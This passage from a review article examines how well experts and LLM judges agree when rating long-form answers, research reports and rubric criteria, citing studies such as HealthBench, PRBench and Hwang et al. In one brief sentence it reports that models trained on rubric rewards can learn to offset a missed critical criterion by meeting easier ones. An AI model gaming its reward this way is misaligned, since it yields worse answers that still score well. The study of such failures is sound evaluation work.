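| Literature coverage | 83% | 59% | 78% |
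| Claim support | 56% | 55% | 75% |
| Structure | 64% | 60% | 75% |
| Research suggestions | 56% | 62% | 74% |
| Overall utility | 86% | 61% | 75% |

On overall utility, the two judges agreed with each other much more often than Qwen3-235B agreed with the experts. LLM judges can share the same biases, so their agreement with each other is poor evidence that they are right. The scoring exaggerates the gap somewhat, because Qwen3-235B could score at most half a point whenever an expert called a tie or rejected both drafts.

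On claim support and research suggestions, Qwen3-235B agreed with the experts about as often as the experts agreed with each other, or more often, so its low scores there don't show that it judged badly. The experts agreed far more on overall utility than on most of the separate aspects, the opposite of what Xu and colleagues' account of disagreement would suggest.

Zhao and colleagues also used the choices to rank nine AI systems and human authors. The experts ranked the human drafts first, while Qwen3-235B ranked them eighth out of ten. It ordered the nine AI systems almost as the experts did, swapping only two adjacent pairs, so its error came almost entirely from undervaluing human writing.

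Other judges did better, with Qwen3-235B scoring 0.47, GPT-5.4 0.77 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 0.81 on a scale where 1 means an identical ranking. When the prompt included research gaps taken from expert drafts and similar comparisons with the experts' verdicts, GPT-5.4 scored 0.95 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.98. However, a ranking is easier to match than a single choice, because errors on individual pairs can cancel out over hundreds of comparisons. For these two judges, Zhao and colleagues report only how well the rankings matched, not how often each judge chose the same draft as an expert.

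## Judging separate aspects instead of an overall preference

Xu and colleagues advised evaluators to hire experts and have them judge aspects such as factuality, completeness and ease of understanding separately, instead of giving an overall preference. If experts disagree mainly because they weigh these qualities differently, asking about one at a time should remove much of the disagreement. The 2023 study didn't test this, because its experts didn't judge each aspect separately.

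### Experts mark the errors

Sachdeva, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Long-form Question Answering*, asked experts to mark errors in the text. Yixiao Song and Mohit Iyyer also worked on the 2023 paper. The team hired three experts in each of seven fields and collected 698 questions, each with a top-voted Reddit reply and an answer by GPT-4. For each question, the experts highlighted faulty passages, explained what was wrong, and then chose the better answer. They marked about 4,700 passages in total, looking for false assumptions in the question, factual errors, irrelevant material, missing information and unhelpful references.

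Sachdeva and colleagues scored each answer's factuality, relevance and completeness as the share of its sentences without an error of that kind, so an answer with errors in two of its ten sentences scores 0.8. Human and GPT-4 answers both scored high on factuality and relevance but low on completeness. The experts preferred GPT-4's answer 81% of the time. Sachdeva and colleagues had told GPT-4 to match the length of the human answer, so length is a less likely explanation for this preference than it was in Xu et al. (2023).

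Xu et al. measured agreement only on overall preference, for about 15% of the questions, and don't report whether experts marked the same errors. Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa, averaged 0.36. It ranged from 0.01 in physics to 0.59 in law, but with only about 15 questions per field, these differences mean little. Because the experts chose GPT-4 so often, an alpha of 0.36 still corresponds to roughly 80% pairwise agreement.

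The published examples also show that aspects are hard to separate. One GPT-4 answer contained the claim that artificial sweeteners in diet soda cause poor overall health. An expert objected that artificial ingredients don't necessarily harm health. This is a dispute about a fact, but the dataset lists it as a completeness error.

A smaller test in the same paper compared agreement on one aspect with agreement on overall preference. Sachdeva and colleagues trained a model to flag incomplete passages and had a second model revise the answers based on those flags. Three annotators then compared the original and revised answers to 150 questions. Their agreement averaged 0.83 on which answer was more comprehensive and 0.31 on which was better overall, where 1 is perfect agreement.

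Xu and colleagues would predict this, but the comparison made it easier to agree on the aspect than on an overall preference. The revisions were meant to fill gaps, and the annotators never found an original answer more comprehensive than its revision. On one set of 50 ambiguous questions, they rated 82% of the pairs equally comprehensive. They then had to pick an overall winner, apparently without the option of a tie, and their agreement was no better than chance (0.02). The test shows that people can agree on an aspect when the difference is obvious or when they can call a tie, but not that they would agree on closer comparisons.

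### Five experts and 600 pairs of research reports

Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, ran a more detailed test on ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark of computer science questions from real users. AI systems answer each question with a research report, and an LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scores it on four aspects:

- **Answer recall:** the share of necessary points that the report covers, according to a rubric that a language model prepared.
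- **Answer relevance:** the share of paragraphs that address the question.
- **Citation recall:** the share of claims that their citations fully support.
- **Citation precision:** the share of citations that support the claim they accompany.

The overall score is the average of the four.

Five experts read reports in sets of three and awarded gold, silver and bronze medals, with ties allowed. Each set took 45 to 50 minutes. The 200 sets gave 600 pairs. Two experts judged each pair, and they reached the same verdict on 55.0% of the pairs.

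That figure is low partly because Hwang and colleagues counted a tie against a clear choice as a full disagreement. They report that counting such cases as half agreements raises agreement to 82.9%, but even if all of the remaining 45% were such cases, this would add only 22.5 points, for a total of 77.5%. Counting them as full agreements could give 82.9%, which would mean the experts picked opposite winners in about 17% of pairs.

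The LLM judge's overall score matched the experts' preferences in 51.6% of pairs, almost as often as the experts matched each other. Its scores for single aspects matched them less often, with relevance lowest at 34.5%. The low figure for relevance could mean that the judge measures relevance badly, or that relevance has little influence on what experts prefer.

To find out which, Hwang and colleagues had five experts rate the aspects themselves. Four of them acted as "near-experts", each judging reports on five questions close to their own field. All five acted as "deep experts", each writing five questions on a topic they knew intimately and judging the reports the systems produced. The table shows how often the LLM judge's score agreed with the expert's verdict on a pair of reports.

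| LLM judge's score | Near-experts: overall preference | Near-experts: same aspect | Deep experts: overall preference | Deep experts: same aspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer recall | 25.0% | 58.3% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Answer relevance | 31.7% | 43.3% | 22.7% | 54.7% |
| Citation recall | 43.3% | 63.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Citation precision | 53.3% | 50.0% | 49.3% | 50.7% |
| Average of the four | 65.0% | 66.7% | 57.3% | 58.7% |

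Near-experts' agreement with the answer recall score rose from 15 of 60 pairs to 35 when they judged separate aspects instead of giving an overall preference. A gain that large is unlikely to be due to chance, especially since deep experts showed a similar one. Anyone who checked the recall score only against overall preferences would have thought it worthless.

Citation precision didn't improve, perhaps because the experts chose which claims to check and often chose different ones than the judge did. When 15 other researchers checked the same claims as the judge, they agreed with it on 69% of claims and 75% of citations. Each check was a yes-or-no question, which is easier to agree on than a verdict that can be a tie.

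The results support using aspect ratings to check aspect scores. They don't show that experts agree more on aspects than on overall preference, because only one expert rated the aspects for each question. They also provide some direct evidence that experts weigh aspects differently. One expert's overall preferences most closely followed their own ratings of relevance and recall, while another's most closely followed citation recall and relevance. Each comparison uses at most 30 pairs.

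Hwang and colleagues also conclude that LLM judges can substitute for near-experts but not for deep experts. They base this on the judge's overall score, which matched near-experts' preferences on 39 of 60 pairs (65.0%) and deep experts' preferences on 43 of 75 (57.3%). Chance could easily produce this gap. The two groups also judged different questions, and Hwang and colleagues had to replace one of the six systems for the deep-expert round.

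In a follow-up, they showed experts 151 passages whose relevance the experts and the judge had rated differently, along with the judge's reasoning where available. The experts kept their own verdict about equally often as near-experts and as deep experts. But they more often switched to the judge's view as near-experts, and more often called the difference subjective as deep experts. People who know less about a topic may be easier to persuade, so their agreement with a judge is weaker evidence that the judge is right.

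### Sound rankings from unreliable verdicts

The LLM judge was much better at ranking the six systems than at judging single pairs. Its ranking had the same best and worst systems as the experts' ranking. Its one large error was placing Elicit, a commercial research assistant, second, when the experts placed it fifth. Without Elicit, the two rankings differ only in the order of two neighbouring systems.

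Suppose a judge comparing reports from two systems picks the better system's report 60% of the time, and its errors are independent. Over 100 pairs of reports, the better system will win the majority about 97% of the time, because most of the errors cancel out.

More comparisons would not have corrected the judge's view of Elicit, because errors that always favour the same system don't cancel out. Hwang and colleagues suspect that the experts marked Elicit down partly because the study had reformatted its reports. Even an accurate ranking of systems is little help to someone who needs to know whether a particular report is good.

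### Experts disagree about single criteria too

A rubric breaks an answer's quality into narrower yes-or-no questions. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, is a large example. Physicians read a conversation and a model's response and decide whether the response meets one criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 such decisions by 186 physicians. The decisions covered 29,511 cases, almost all of them judged by only two physicians. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of the cases.

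Borgohain and Mariathas then estimated the sources of variation in the verdicts. Differences between criteria, some of which are harder to meet, explain 15.8% of it, while differences in how strict physicians are explain only 2.4%. The other 81.8% comes from the particular case, how a given physician reacts to it, or inconsistent grading. They couldn't separate these three sources because no physician graded the same case twice. Removing the votes of seven physicians with unusual grading patterns changed the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

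A physician who judges one criterion doesn't have to weigh it against others, so these splits can't come from physicians weighting aspects differently. Vague questions explain some of them. Physicians split in 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or used ambiguous wording, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain, so the odds of a split were about 2.5 times as high. In a separate comparison, missing context alone made the odds about 1.6 times as high.

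Physicians disagreed in only 13.4% of cases where the question was clear but the medicine itself was uncertain. This makes sense if they can agree that a response handled an open medical question well. Better-written test cases should therefore reduce disagreement, but probably not by much, because these categories explain only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians disagree.

Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent disagreement by wording the criteria carefully in *PRBench*, Scale AI's test of legal and financial advice. Professionals wrote 19,356 criteria for 1,100 tasks. Each criterion had to cover a single point, contain all the information needed to check it, and be objective enough for most readers to agree on whether a response met it. Independent experts accepted 93.9% of the criteria as valid.

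Pairs of experts then graded responses by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 101 tasks, and their kappa was 0.589. If responses met half of the criteria, this would correspond to about 79% agreement. The LLM judges GPT-4.1 and o4-mini agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, with kappas of 0.605 and 0.603. Claude Haiku 4.5's kappa was 0.535. The two better judges could replace a second expert without lowering agreement, but that doesn't show they are right when experts disagree.

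Comparing HealthBench with the 2023 study does not show that criteria help, because the result depends on the measure. HealthBench's disagreement rate is lower, at 22.5% compared with the 29% of questions that divided experts in 2023. But physicians judged that responses met the criterion 77% of the time, so chance alone would produce 65% agreement, and kappa is only about 0.37, below every value in the 2023 study.

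Agreement also depends on which systems are compared. When Hwang and colleagues looked only at two very different systems, their experts agreed on 73.1% of pairs. For the two systems they ranked highest, the same experts, following the same instructions, agreed on 55.3%. A disagreement about one of the 16 or 17 criteria in a typical PRBench task may hardly change the total score, whereas a disagreement about an overall preference reverses the label.

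A fair comparison would have the same people judge the same answers both by aspect and overall. The two tests closest to this had opposite results. Sachdeva and colleagues' annotators agreed more on comprehensiveness than on overall preference, but researchers in LitReview Arena agreed more on overall utility than on most aspects.

### Who sets the weights?

To rank systems or train a model, developers need a single number for each answer, so somebody has to combine the aspects again. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the standard formula for rubric rewards. Each criterion has a weight *w*, which is negative for faults, and a verdict *s*, which is 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't:

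reward = (sum of all *w* × *s*) / (sum of the positive weights)

Results below 0 count as 0, and results above 1 count as 1.

Suppose a rubric for the question "How do jellyfish function without brains?" gives 5 points for explaining the nerve ring, 2 for an example, 2 for everyday language and 1 for brevity. A long, technical answer that explains the nerve ring but gives no example earns 5 of 10 points, or 0.5. A short answer in everyday language that gives an example but doesn't mention nerves also earns 0.5.

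Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, criticise fixed points because they can give such different answers the same reward. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes how a model trained on these rewards can learn to make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easier ones. One remedy is to group criteria so that a response earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group.

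PRBench's experts set the weights by first placing each criterion on a six-level scale from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", then choosing a number between −10 and 10. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) also lists weights that developers learn from preference data or adjust during training. Weights learned from overall preferences still depend on the overall judgment that Xu and colleagues wanted to drop.

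Equal weights don't solve the problem either. If a judge scores one criterion 0.9 when a response meets it and 0.1 when it doesn't, but scores another 0.6 and 0.4, the first criterion affects the reward four times as much.

The judge can also combine the separate aspects itself. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) had an LLM judge read the whole rubric and give a single rating. They trained the same small model with the same rubrics under each of five judges, and its HealthBench score rose from 0.257 to between 0.296 and 0.339, depending on the judge.

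Averaging the ratings of two judges gave 0.307, lower than the better judge's score alone. Ignoring responses on which the two strongly disagreed raised the score to 0.347. This gain is hard to interpret because GPT-4o-mini, one of the five training judges, also graded the final test. Liu and colleagues treat disagreement as a sign of an unreliable reward, whereas Xu and colleagues see it as information about what people value.

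Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, show that a rubric without weights may not determine a winner. For example, someone asks how to get to campus. Answer A names two options and mentions the cost, while answer B picks one option and stays within 12 words. Each answer meets two of the four criteria. If A's criteria have weights of 0.35 each and B's have 0.15 each, A wins by 0.70 to 0.30. Swapping the weights reverses the result. They propose declaring a winner only if every permitted set of weights favours the same answer.

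LLM judges often pick a winner even when aspects conflict. Pan and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol 200 pairs with such a conflict, each in both orders, without specifying how to weight the aspects. It chose a winner in 176 of 400 trials, and in 119 of those it didn't state the assumption behind its choice. When explicitly told to leave conflicts undecided, it never chose a winner.

How people weigh aspects affects their overall preference only when the aspects favor different responses, but people can disagree even when the aspects don't conflict. Pan and colleagues examined comparisons from MultiPref, a dataset in which four people rate each pair of responses on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and also give an overall preference. They selected 2,707 comparisons in which both one rater's ratings and the average of the other three raters' ratings favored a response, though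 not always the same one, on at least one aspect and put it behind on none. Predicting the rater's overall preference from their own aspect ratings gave the wrong answer in only 16 cases (0.6%), while predicting it from the other raters' average gave the wrong answer in 780 (29%).

Different weights can't explain those 780 cases, because no aspect favoured the other response. The raters disagreed about the aspects, and asking about each one separately would not have removed that disagreement. The 0.6% may be artificially low, since people who like a response may rate everything about it more generously. The selection also leaves out all cases where aspects conflict, so we can't tell from it whether disagreement about aspects or about weights is more common.

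In another dataset, HUMAINE, 78% of 30,425 comparisons had no conflict among four criteria. Pan and colleagues then required each criterion to count for between 20% and 40% of the total, which settled another 756 comparisons. These results contradicted the person's overall choice in 3.9% of cases, compared with 0.9% where the criteria didn't conflict. If safety could count for up to 55%, 238 of the 756 would become undecided again, because safety alone favoured the other response. The choice between these limits depends on how much safety should matter.

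Inferring weights from people's choices is less accurate. Pan and colleagues used up to four earlier comparisons from each of 80 MultiPref raters to narrow down that rater's weights. This settled 110 more comparisons, but it contradicted the rater in 16 of the 106 where the rater had a clear preference.

Asking experts to describe their standards may not work either. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, tried to make a small language model reproduce the scores that nine experts had given business proposals. With only background information about each expert, the model matched 20% to 39% of the scores. Adding the expert's stated criteria lowered the match for seven of the nine, by up to 13 points. The editing method may have caused part of this drop. The experts also wrote their criteria after scoring the proposals, so they may have been justifying their scores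 rather than describing how they had reached them.
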